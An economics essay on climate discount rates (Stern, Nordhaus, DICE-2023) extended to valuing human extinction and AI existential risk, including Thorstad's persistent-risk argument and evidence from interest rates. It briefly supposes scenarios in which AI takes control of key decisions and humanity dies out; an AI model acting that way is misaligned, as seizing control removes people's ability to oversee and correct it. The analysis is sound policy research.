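A declining discount rate brings Nordhaus's long-run rate closer to Stern's while keeping his short-run rate comparable to the returns on other investments. It also makes the value placed on the far future depend on the lowest rate the analyst considers possible, which is the rate she has the least evidence about.

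### Nordhaus's revised model

Nordhaus had been lowering his own discount rate since 2007. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) records that he cut η from 2 in DICE-2007 to 1.45 in DICE-2016. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) presents a draft of the next version, which cuts ρ from 1.5% to 1.0% and sets η at 1.5. The stated purpose was to follow market interest rates down. The changes lowered the average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 only slightly, from 4.2% to 3.9%.

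Barrage and Nordhaus rebuilt the discount rate calculation for the published version of *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024). They start from a risk-free return of 2% and add a premium for the risk of climate investments. The premium is 5 percentage points multiplied by the "climate beta", which measures how closely the payoff from cutting emissions follows the rest of the economy. They choose a beta of 0.5, so the near-term rate is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5%. The rate declines over time because they also include the correction for uncertain growth.

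The risk-free rate in Nordhaus's later model matches the experts' median and weakens one of his original objections to Stern. He had complained that Stern's ρ and η did not fit market data, but at 2% growth they give a rate of 2.1%, almost exactly the risk-free rate in his own later model. The remaining gap between Nordhaus's rate and Stern's is mostly the risk premium, which is unrelated to how much future people matter.

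The premium rests on weak evidence. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that estimates of the climate beta have "a thin empirical basis" and that the gap between returns on shares and bonds remains unexplained. The present value also depends on how they apply the premium. At a constant 4.5%, damage of $1,000 in a century has a present value of $11. Weitzman's method also treats climate damage as half connected to the economy, but he would have averaged the present values at 2% and 7%, the rates for a beta of 0 and a beta of 1. That gives $68, about six times as much.

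### How much of the change came from discounting?

The best policy in DICE-2023 is much stronger than the one in the 2007 model. It would raise the average world carbon price from about $6 per ton of carbon dioxide to $115 by 2050 and limit warming in 2100 to 2.6°C, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. Lower discounting explains only part of the change, because Barrage and Nordhaus also nearly doubled the damage estimate from DICE-2016. They estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.1%. Of that, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies, 1 comes from climate tipping points, and the remaining 0.5 is their own allowance for harms the studies omit.

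They also revised the climate science. Earlier versions of the model did not account for the fact that oceans and land absorb a smaller share of carbon dioxide as emissions accumulate. One comparison of detailed models found that 30% of a modest release of carbon would remain in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a very large one.

Changing one assumption at a time in the model separates the effect of discounting from that of damage. The costs below come from Barrage and Nordhaus. The other two columns come from the official results listed in DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results*, which documents an independent replication of the model.

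| Run | Social cost of carbon in 2020, per ton of CO₂ | Emissions cut in 2050 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | $50 | 39% | 2.6°C |
| Constant 5% discount rate | $32 | 29% | 2.9°C |
| Constant 4% | $49 | 36% | 2.8°C |
| Constant 3% | $87 | 47% | 2.5°C |
| Constant 2% | $176 | 66% | 2.1°C |
| Constant 1% | $485 | 72% | 1.8°C |
| Standard discounting, damage three times higher | $124 | 65% | 1.9°C |

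Tripling the damage raises the social cost of carbon less than lowering the discount rate to 2% does, but the two changes justify almost the same emissions cuts in 2050. Warming is slightly greater in the 2% run, partly because people who discount less also save more, so the economy is larger and emits more in the early years. The tripled damage comes from a separate review of the literature that puts the loss at 9% of output for 3°C of warming. An economist who keeps Nordhaus's discounting but accepts that review ends up with a policy close to the one Stern wanted.

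Without higher damage estimates, the case for keeping warming well below 2°C depends entirely on a low discount rate. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) started from DICE-2016's values and lowered ρ and η until the optimal policy met that target. This required a ρ of 0.35% and an η of 0.35, giving a discount rate of about 1.4%. These values were chosen only to meet the target, and the paper offers no ethical or economic defence of them.

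Different models now agree fairly well once they use the same discount rate. In 2022, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* used a separately built model with a near-term rate of 2% and put the social cost of carbon at $185 per ton, compared with $176 in DICE-2023. That model's 90% range, from $44 to $413, is much wider than the gap between the two estimates. The DICE damage formula is not suited to warming above 4°C, so it cannot settle Weitzman's argument about the worst outcomes.

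### Official rates and the choice of ρ

Official practice is a poor guide to which side had the better argument, because the US government adopted the lower rate only briefly. Its official social cost of carbon was still $51 per ton in 2022, and in 2023 it revised its guidance to lower the standard discount rate from 3% to 2%. Ben Groom, who worked on both surveys, said in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that the philosophers' answers would help build support for the revision. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 guidance, with rates of 3% and 7%.

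Agreement on a 2% rate is some evidence against high values of ρ. With the experts' median growth forecast of 1.6%, the Ramsey formula gives 2% if ρ is 0.1% and η is about 1.2. With Nordhaus's old ρ of 1.5%, η would have to be about 0.3, which is below almost every published estimate. But uncertainty about growth weakens this evidence. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that such uncertainty lowers the risk-free rate by about 1 point on average across the world, in which case a ρ of 1.4% and an η of 1 would also give 2%.

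Agreement on 2% therefore does not settle ρ, just as Nordhaus's 2007 runs did not. The welfare of someone living a century from now counts 90% as much as that of someone alive today if ρ is 0.1%, and 25% as much if it is 1.4%. Modellers still test several values. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds an AI sector to DICE-2023, calls the discount rate "one of the most debated parameters" in the field and repeats its analysis with the philosophers' average, the DICE-2016 value and Stern's value.

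## Whether the Ramsey formula can price human extinction

The Ramsey formula can value the money people spend on preventing extinction, but not extinction itself. The reason, as Stern's team warned, is that a discount rate values only small changes along a given path of the economy. To compare two very different paths, an economist has to add up the welfare on each and compare the totals.

The formula holds U′(c), the welfare from an extra unit of consumption in a given year, fixed. Suppose η is 2 and consumption per person is 1. Losing 1% of consumption lowers welfare by 0.0101 units, and multiplying the lost consumption by U′ gives 0.01, which is close enough. Losing 90% lowers welfare by 9 units, but the same multiplication gives only 0.9.

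*On discounting non-marginal policy decisions and cost-benefit analysis of climate-change policy* applies the warning to climate change, and requires expected utility to be calculated separately for a world that lets emissions grow and a world that stabilises them. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, explain how Stern's team then reduced the two totals to one figure. The team looked for a third path that grows as fast as the undamaged economy, starts some percentage lower, and has the same total discounted welfare as the damaged economy. They reported that percentage as the loss.

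After extinction there is no consumption, so g and r are undefined. One of Tarsney's conditions for ηg to measure welfare correctly is that policy changes consumption only slightly and does not change the size of the population. Extinction violates both parts of this condition.

Even a single death does not fit the formula well. Tarsney imagines someone who consumes $50,000 a year for 100 years and gets 100 units of well-being from each year. If she consumes $40,000 a year instead, she loses $1 million of consumption over her life and 1,000 units of well-being. If she keeps consuming $50,000 a year but dies at 80, she loses the same $1 million but 2,000 units of well-being. The second loss is larger because she loses whole years of life, rather than just the least valuable part of each year's spending. Growing wealth is a reason to discount the first kind of loss but not the second.

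### How the growth term cancels

An economist can still put a value in today's money on a year of life in the future. An extra year at consumption c adds U(c) to welfare, and an extra unit of goods adds U′(c). In goods of its own time, the year is therefore worth

U(c)/U′(c).

Discounting those goods over t years, by the reasoning that produced the Ramsey formula, means multiplying by

e^(−ρt) × U′(c)/U′(c₀),

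where c₀ is consumption today. U′(c) appears once below the line and once above it, so it cancels and leaves

**e^(−ρt) × U(c)/U′(c₀).**

The term ηg measures how fast U′(c) falls as people grow richer, so it drops out when U′(c) does. It accounts for 4 of the 5.5 percentage points in Nordhaus's discount rate, and the remaining 1.5 points are ρ. Richer people value an extra dollar less, so they would give up more dollars for a year of life, and that increase offsets the ηg part of the discount on those dollars.

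A person who consumes $60,000 a year might value a year of life at four times that, or $240,000. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over forty remaining years, gives about the same figure. On Nordhaus's figures, a similar person a century from now would consume $443,000 a year. An extra dollar is worth about a fifty-fifth as much to this richer person, and a year of life is about a fifth better, so a year of life would be worth $15.9 million before discounting. Discounted at 5.5% a year, that is about $65,000, or 27% of the value of a year of life today. Discounting today's value at ρ alone gives 22%. The first figure is higher because it includes the improvement in the year itself.

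The common mistake is to assume that a year of life will still be worth $240,000 in a century and to discount that value at 5.5%. This gives about $980, but the correct value is 66 times higher.

British official guidance already makes roughly this correction for health. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a general rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5 points for pure time preference, 1 for catastrophic risk and 2 for rising wealth. Freeman and Groom (2026) completed an independent review of these rates for the Treasury in June, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Its short companion report, *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, notes that health has its own rate of 1.5%, on the argument that the wealth effect is not relevant to it. A health benefit thirty years away therefore keeps 64% of its value, compared with 36% for an ordinary financial benefit.

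The extent of the cancellation depends on how fast the value of a year of life rises. *The Value of Health and Longevity* derives a social value of better health that increases with lifetime income. Trachtenberg, writing about American safety regulation, argues that rising living standards and the rising value regulators should assign to a life could offset the discounting of future lives, "perhaps completely".

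The lower discount rate for life-years follows from using the same η throughout. If the value of a year of life rose only in line with income, at 2% a year, subtracting that growth from the 5.5% discount rate for goods would leave an effective rate of 3.5%. But η could not then stay at 2. If a year of life is worth four times yearly consumption, the model gives a value that rises in line with income only when η is about 0.75, and that η would also lower the discount rate for goods to 3%.

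A weaker point in the calculation is the choice of zero on the welfare scale. This choice doesn't affect the value of small changes in consumption, because adding a constant to everyone's U leaves U′ unchanged, but it greatly affects the value of extinction. With η at 2, the usual formula is U(c) = −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so extinction would look like an improvement. The example above used U(c) = 5 − 1/c, with today's $60,000 as one unit, because that values a year of life at four times consumption. It also implies that a life on less than $12,000 a year is worse than no life. Billions of people live on less than that, and few of them would agree. Economists can use what rich people pay for safety to estimate how those people value their own years, but these payments are a poor guide to where a life stops being worth living.

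### Extinction in ten years

Suppose that population and yearly welfare would otherwise stay constant forever, and that extinction comes in ten years. Adding up the lost years, each discounted at ρ, gives

e^(−10ρ)/ρ

years of humanity's present welfare. That is 990 years at Stern's ρ of 0.1% and 57 years at Nordhaus's 1.5%. The last column below repeats the common mistake by giving each year a constant money value and discounting it at r.

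| Values | ρ | r | Loss, discounting welfare at ρ | Loss, wrongly using r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1.4% | 990 years | 62 years |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 57 years | 10 years |
| Nordhaus's run with Stern's ρ and η = 3 | 0.1% | 6.1% | 990 years | 9 years |

Discounting lives at the rate meant for consumption shrinks the loss more than fivefold on Nordhaus's values and sixteenfold on Stern's. An analyst who adopts the Stern Review's 1.4% out of concern for the future, and applies it to lives, gets a figure close to the one Nordhaus's values give when lives are discounted correctly. The 990-year figure also rests on the assumption that policy cannot change Stern's 0.1% hazard.

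The 17-fold gap between 990 and 57 matters only if people alive now bear most of the cost of prevention. Under Stern's method, as Sterner and Persson describe it, a 1% risk of extinction in ten years is as bad as a permanent loss of 3.9% of consumption at Stern's ρ and 3.4% at Nordhaus's. This assumes that η is 1, consumption is constant, and a year of life is worth four times yearly consumption. The two figures are close because a low ρ gives more weight both to the lost lives and to the consumption that later generations would give up.

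The result is very different if the present generation pays the whole cost in one year. To lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 50,000, people should give up to 7.6% of that year's consumption at Stern's ρ, but only 0.5% at Nordhaus's. To lower it by 1 in 1,000 at Stern's ρ, converting the gain into goods at today's marginal utility, U′, gives a price of about four years' consumption, which nobody can pay in one year. Comparing total welfare instead gives 98% of the year's consumption, which is an absurd sacrifice but a possible one. Stern's warning about large changes therefore also applies to the cost of prevention when that cost is not small.

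### What market returns leave open

Nordhaus's DICE runs gave almost the same carbon price with ρ at 0.1% as at 1.5%, once he had raised η to match market returns. But the loss from extinction in ten years equals 990 years of welfare at today's level if ρ is 0.1%, and 57 years if it is 1.5%. Nordhaus used the runs to price carbon, so the comparison with extinction is an inference from his results, not his own finding. If it is right, data on returns can determine how much to spend on protecting future income but still leave the value of survival uncertain by a factor of 17.

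A descriptive economist could reply that other evidence, such as the gambles people accept, bears on η, and that once she knows η she can work out ρ from the market return. But she would need to know η precisely, because at Nordhaus's return and growth rate, the loss is about 20 years if η is 1 and 990 years if η is 2.7. Economists have defended a range that includes both values, and a value slightly above 2.7 makes ρ negative, so the sum has no limit.

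Studies of how people trade their own health now against their own health later measure impatience, which, as Schelling observed, concerns a person's own consumption. Cowen (2007) makes the related point in *Caring about the Distant Future* that great-great-grandchildren who do not yet exist "are not sitting around, waiting impatiently" for their benefits.

### Compensation when nobody is left

Nordhaus's opportunity-cost argument depends on people in the next century being able to bear the damage, collect the returns on other investments and still be better off overall. Extinction would leave no one to collect those returns.

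Parfit had already found the weak step in the general argument in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. He imagines a policy that might cause genetic deformities, with the government paying each victim a fixed sum. The government must set aside nearly the whole sum now for a victim born next year, but it can invest much less for one born in twenty years because the money will grow. Parfit accepts this as a reason to worry less about the later deformity, but only because the compensation is cheaper. If the government will not pay, the reason disappears, and an analyst who has built it into a discount rate may not notice.

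He also observes that some benefits cannot earn a return. If an airport destroys countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year, and nobody could have reinvested next year's enjoyment to produce more later. Cowen makes the same point about well-being in general, which people cannot invest as they invest dollars. A year of life cannot be invested this way either.

A billion dollars spent on preventing extinction could instead have gone to hospitals. If hospitals can save a life for $5 million, the billion would save 200 people. If an analyst counts only the eight billion people now alive, the prevention programme has to lower the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 40 million to save as many in expectation. Tarsney, following the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, holds that an analyst can make such comparisons directly, by listing what each use of the money would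 achieve, without using a discount rate to represent the alternatives.

The market return also matters in the futures where humanity survives anyway. If the risk of extinction is 1%, then in 99 cases out of 100 there will be people who would have inherited the capital spent on prevention, and their loss is part of its cost. A dollar invested at 5.5% grows to $245 in a century. When r equals the market return, that $245 has a present value of $1, so the cost needs no adjustment. At Stern's 1.4%, it has a present value of $60. An economist who uses Stern's values while investments earn 5.5% should therefore count a dollar taken from investment as costing up to $60, if people would have reinvested every return for a century. If they would have invested only 15 cents of the dollar and spent the rest, the cost is about $10.

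This is the most serious objection to the 990-year figure, because it can cancel much of the difference between Stern and Nordhaus. It does not work against someone who combines Stern's ρ with an η of 2.7. Her discount rate for goods already matches the market rate, so the opportunity cost of spending a dollar is one dollar, and she still values the lost future at 990 years.

Returns on capital also affect when to spend. If the danger is ten years away, a dollar invested for nine years at 5.5% will buy $1.64 worth of safety research. Waiting is worthwhile only if research done in the final year is at least 61% as effective per dollar as research done now.

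The compensation argument is stronger when a catastrophe leaves survivors. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity and left most buildings and machines intact, the survivors could use accumulated wealth to rebuild, feed themselves and treat the injured. An economist can discount the survivors' lost income at r, which includes the growth term, but should still discount the lost years of life at ρ, because money can't compensate the dead.

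### Whose lost years count

The 990-year and 57-year figures both depend on the assumption that preventing a good life from beginning is a loss. Many people reject this assumption. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and someone who never exists is not worse off.

Such views differ in whom they leave out. Tarsney distinguishes future people, who do not exist yet, from merely potential people, whose existence depends on present decisions. A child born in five years is a future person but not a merely potential one, because she would exist whether or not extinction followed five years later. The figures below again assume extinction in ten years, and a stable population with evenly spread ages in which everyone would otherwise live to 80.

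| Whose lost years count | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would ever have lived | 990 years | 57 years |
| Everyone alive when extinction comes | 39 years | 24 years |
| Only people alive today | 30 years | 19 years |

Leaving out merely potential people reduces the loss about 26-fold at Stern's ρ, more than switching to Nordhaus's ρ does. It also removes most of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus, because the loss is then 39 at Stern's ρ and 24 at Nordhaus's, a ratio of only 1.6. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore care little about which ρ is used and still regard extinction in ten years as an enormous loss.

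A high discount rate is not a substitute for the view that only people alive today matter. Under that view, the weight on each future year should fall to zero over about a century, as those people die, and stay there. At a ρ of 1.5%, a year of life two centuries from now still has 5% of its full weight. Tarsney adds that indifference to potential people does not grow with time and gives no reason to discount anything else an analyst counts.

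Tarsney cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that a technologically advanced humanity might produce as much as 10⁵⁴ years of experience. On that estimate, assuming a constant population is far too modest. If population grows by even 0.5% a year, the loss at Nordhaus's ρ rises from 57 years to 90. At Stern's ρ the loss has no limit, because the number of people grows faster than their weight falls. Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk outweighs nearly everything else. Tarsney sees three ways to resist this conclusion: arguing that the risk is too small or too hard to change, limiting what morality can demand, or denying that potential people count. He finds the first implausible at such stakes and argues that the other two do not support a discount rate.

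Stern's argument for impartiality does not settle the matter either, because it applies to a future generation only if that generation exists. It supports a low ρ for people who will be born whatever happens, which covers most of climate policy, but it leaves open whether anyone has a duty to ensure that future generations exist. An economist who uses the 990 years must also assume that the absence of good lives is itself a loss, and neither Stern's ethics nor Nordhaus's market data can justify that assumption.

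## How to treat extinction risk that policy can change

Stern's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year works as a discount rate because climate policy does not change it. Policy on AI risk, however, aims to change the chance of survival. An analyst who includes the danger from AI in ρ and then uses ρ to value a policy that reduces that danger will get the wrong answer.

### Counting the danger twice

To compare a forecast about AI with Stern's figure, an analyst has to convert it into a yearly rate. If the probability of extinction over T years is p, the constant yearly hazard is

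h = −ln(1 − p)/T.

An illustrative extinction risk of 10% over ten years, not an estimate, equals a hazard of 1.05% a year, about ten times Stern's. Even a 1% risk over the decade would about equal Stern's allowance for all causes of extinction combined.

Suppose the 10% risk ends after ten years and a policy could remove it completely. Suppose also that population and welfare would otherwise stay constant, and that the background hazard is Stern's 0.1% a year. With the policy, humanity can expect the equivalent of 1,000 years of present welfare. Without it, the figure is about 900, so the policy is worth about 100 years.

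An analyst who extends Stern's method carelessly might count the danger from AI twice, as the harm that the policy prevents and as a reason to care less about the people it saves. She might reason that ρ stands for extinction risk and that AI has raised it to 1.15%, which makes an endless future worth only 87 years. She would then multiply this by the 10% probability of losing that future and value the policy at about 9 years, less than a tenth of the correct figure. The 87-year figure is correct only if the danger never ends, but in this example it ends after a decade even without the policy.

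The correct method separates two hazards. The background hazard, b, includes every danger that stays the same whichever policy the government chooses. The policy-dependent hazard is the danger from AI under one particular policy. If A(t) is that hazard added up from now until year t, the probability of surviving to year t is

e^(−bt) × e^(−A(t)).

The analyst calculates expected welfare under each policy using that policy's A(t), then subtracts one total from the other. She includes in ρ only b and any preference for earlier welfare that she accepts on other grounds.

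A policy that lowers the risk of extinction over the decade from 10% to 9% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, a gain worth about 10 years of welfare. Reducing those 10 years further to reflect the remaining 9% risk would count that risk twice.

An extinction risk counts as background for a decision-maker who cannot change it. A climate ministry cannot change the risk from AI, so it should allow for that risk when it values a sea wall. But a risk of 1.05% a year that ends after ten years reduces the value of all later benefits by only 10%. If the ministry permanently added 1.05 points to its discount rate instead, it would reduce the value of benefits a century away by 65%.

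### Passing and lasting dangers

The example assumed that the danger from AI ends. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) treats extinction risk as something society can pay to reduce, and also considers cases without that assumption. In some scenarios humanity dies out as soon as AI takes control of the main decisions, and in others it dies out later, after a chance event or once the AI gains a new capability.

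The value of reducing the risk now depends heavily on the later danger. The table shows the value of an immediate, one-off cut of one percentage point in the risk if a further AI hazard of 1% a year follows for different periods. In the last column, Nordhaus's 1.5% is assumed to include the background hazard.

| How long the further 1% a year lasts | Value of the future at ρ = 0.1% | Value of the cut at ρ = 0.1% | Value of the cut at ρ = 1.5% |
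|---|---|---|---|
| It does not occur | 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.67 years |
| 50 years | 615 years | 6.2 years | 0.48 years |
| 100 years | 394 years | 3.9 years | 0.42 years |
| 200 years | 192 years | 1.9 years | 0.40 years |
| Forever | 91 years | 0.9 years | 0.40 years |

At Stern's ρ, the cut in risk is worth eleven times as much if the danger ends at once as it is if the danger lasts forever. At Nordhaus's ρ, the ratio is only 1.7, because he gives later centuries little weight whether or not the danger ends. Someone who accepts Stern's ethics therefore needs to forecast what happens after advanced AI arrives, while that forecast matters much less to someone who uses Nordhaus's ρ.

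A lasting danger also changes which policies are worth most. If the 1% hazard would otherwise continue forever, permanently reducing it to 0.9% raises the value of the future from 91 years to 100. That 9-year gain is ten times that of the one-off cut, so a permanent inspection system that made each year slightly safer could be worth more than a single successful intervention.

### Thorstad's argument from persistent risk

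The philosopher David Thorstad has turned this effect into a general objection to the claim that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, a digest written for the Global Priorities Institute, sets out the argument. It starts from a model in which every century is equally valuable and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, R, in each one. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future, in centuries, is

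(1 − R)/R.

If the extinction risk per century, R, is 20%, the future is worth 4 centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If R is 2%, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and removing this century's risk entirely would add one century whatever the value of R. The gain doesn't depend on R because a higher risk gives policy more to remove but leaves a shorter future to save, and these two effects cancel exactly.

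Reducing this century's extinction risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the future is more dangerous. A cut of one percentage point is worth 5 years if R is 20% and 50 years if R is 2%. Many people who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction also believe that the risk is high, and Thorstad argues that this belief weakens their case.

He then tests whether more generous assumptions support it. Permanently halving the risk from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 9, a large gain but not an astronomical one. If each century is more valuable than the last, cutting a total risk of about 19% by a tenth is worth between 0.5 and 4.5 times the value of the present century. A much larger result requires assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period of less than fifty centuries after which risk falls below 1% a century, and that value grows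 throughout.

Thorstad examines three reasons to believe that extinction risk will fall very low, and rejects all of them. Humanity might grow wiser, but he doubts that better cooperation or more patient governments would reduce the risk that much. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do in a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, but that model links danger to consumption, and Thorstad thinks new technology is the more likely source. Settling other planets would protect people from some disasters, but probably not from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

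Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the period of danger, but says the question is too difficult to address in the paper. Larks, a commenter on Harris's summary, objects that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thinks Thorstad was right to keep the paper to one subject and considers it wishful thinking that AI would reduce every risk almost to zero for the rest of time. The omission doesn't change Thorstad's calculation, but the calculation applies to AI policy only if dangers of similar size continue after advanced AI arrives.

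### The chance of long-lasting safety

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, argues that the danger from AI may well be temporary. The risk of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it, but the arrival of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) may be a transition that humanity either survives or does not. Such AI may also be impossible to build, in which case the danger never existed. Whether it can be built has one fixed answer, so treating that uncertainty as a hazard that recurs every year exaggerates the long-run risk.

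The essay adds that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might suppress other dangers. Wei Dai, another commenter on Harris's summary, doubts that a risk of 10% a century could continue indefinitely even without such a superintelligence. An advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat, so the risk would persist only if some threat had no affordable defence. He guesses there is about a 20% chance that such a threat exists.

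None of this shows that the danger will end, but a stronger reply to Thorstad requires only uncertainty about whether it will. A fixed hazard of 0.1% a year gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years, which is roughly how long people have been farming. Only someone almost certain that the hazard will never fall could believe that figure. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests that Stern's hazard is at least ten times too high even today. An analyst who gives even odds to 0.1% and 0.01% should average the expected futures of 1,000 and 10,000 years, as Weitzman averaged present values. The average is 5,500 years, so a one-percentage-point cut in the risk from AI is worth 55 years instead of 10.

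The same averaging applies to Thorstad's case of lasting danger. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a further hazard of 1% a year continues forever, making the future worth 91 years, and a 5% chance that the total hazard soon falls to 0.001% a year, making the future worth 100,000 years. The average is about 5,090 years, so a one-percentage-point cut is worth 51 years instead of 0.9. Almost all of this value comes from the 5% chance. The two cases would contribute equally only if the probability of lasting safety were about 1 in 1,100.

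Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires great confidence that safety will not last. But the reply makes the value of AI policy depend almost entirely on the probability of a very long future, and there is hardly any evidence about that probability. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which its author called a subjective judgement when asked. At Nordhaus's ρ, the argument makes little difference, because even a perfectly safe future is worth no more than 67 years.

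### What dangerous AI would do to interest rates

Economists who take their discount rate from the market can double-count extinction risk without estimating it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that most standard models predict higher real interest rates if investors expect AI to cause extinction. People who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save, and lenders can charge more when savings are scarce. Expecting rapid growth has the same effect, because people who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save.

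In the Ramsey formula, fear of extinction raises ρ and faster expected growth raises g. If ρ is 1% a year and η is 1, growth of 1% a year would give an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% would give 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth to define the arrival of transformative AI that benefits people.

Suppose investors come to believe in the AI hazard of 1.05% a year, and this raises Nordhaus's market return from 5.5% to 6.55%. The higher rate is right for valuing a factory, which will earn nothing if everyone is dead. But an economist who keeps η and g unchanged would infer that ρ had risen from 1.5% to 2.55%. Using that ρ, she would value the loss from extinction in ten years at 30 years of welfare instead of 57. Preventing extinction would therefore seem less valuable because investors thought it more likely.

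Higher expected growth could also mislead an economist. If investors expected growth of 3% instead of 2%, the market return would rise to 7.5%. If she kept her old growth forecast, she would infer a ρ of 3.5% and value the same loss at 20 years. Growth should not reduce the value of future lives in this way, because ηg cancels when the benefit is a year of life. To correct both errors, she has to remove the AI hazard and the extra growth from the market rate before valuing AI policy. She cannot determine from the interest rate alone how much of each to remove.

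### Do interest rates respond as predicted?

Chow and colleagues have better evidence about growth than about extinction. They compared ten-year growth forecasts with real interest rates, which they measured using inflation-linked bonds where possible and survey forecasts of inflation for a larger group of countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the variation in interest-rate changes.

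Chow and colleagues draw their evidence on mortality mainly from studies of individuals, and they found little research on dangers that threaten a whole population. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who expects to die early may still save for her children, which she has no reason to do if they will die too.

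In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within historical norms and far below what expectations of 30% growth would produce. He acknowledged that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

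His caution applies even more strongly to extinction. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years would add only about one percentage point to interest rates. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. The level of interest rates can therefore be evidence against an imminent growth explosion but almost no evidence about a 10% risk of extinction.

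### Reasons why rates might fall

The prediction that rapid growth would raise interest rates depends on people valuing an extra dollar less in the future. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a model by Philip Trammell in which new products keep extra spending valuable however rich people become. In that case, rapid growth would not raise interest rates, although expected extinction still would. Greater uncertainty about future income can lower rates by making people save as a precaution.

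Inequality might have a larger effect. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises annual growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may become poorer. Anyone using Nordhaus's method would then have to choose between two market returns more than 20 percentage points apart.

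Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how bond markets respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They also found falling yields in an earlier version, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

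To check whether chance could explain this, they repeatedly assigned the releases to random trading days in the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the fall was significant at the 5% level within 15 trading days of a release, but not within 30. They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

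In the simplest version of Chow and colleagues' theory, this would mean that AI progress made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the lower chance of an extreme outcome were the whole explanation, each release would have cut investors' estimate of its yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.93% a year, or about 25% a decade, which is hard to believe.

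Andrews and Farboodi also directly test the extinction explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day both become worthless if humanity dies out. A change in extinction risk alone would therefore leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio changed for long maturities, so beliefs about extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

Maresca's model is one alternative explanation. Another is that AI makes wealthy households richer and they save much of the gain. A third is that faster growth would strengthen the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, though the cost of insuring against a US default showed little sustained movement around the releases. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and the finding itself rests on only 30 events, many of them close together.

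If the market return fell by 0.1 percentage points because rich households saved more, neither the danger of extinction nor anyone's concern for future people would have changed. But an economist who followed the market and attributed the fall to ρ would lower ρ from 1.5% to 1.4%, which would raise her estimate of the loss from extinction in ten years from 57 years of welfare to 62.

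## What drives economic estimates of AI catastrophe

Replacing Nordhaus's values for the pure rate of time preference (ρ) and the consumption elasticity (η) with Stern's raised the carbon price in the DICE model tenfold. In estimates of AI catastrophe, ρ has no consistent effect. It barely changes estimates that count only the deaths of people alive today, but it changes the result more than a hundredfold when the danger from AI never ends. In one case, a lower ρ, which gives the future more weight, makes a gamble on AI look better. The probability of catastrophe, how much safety money can buy, and η often matter more than ρ.

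### Trading growth against survival

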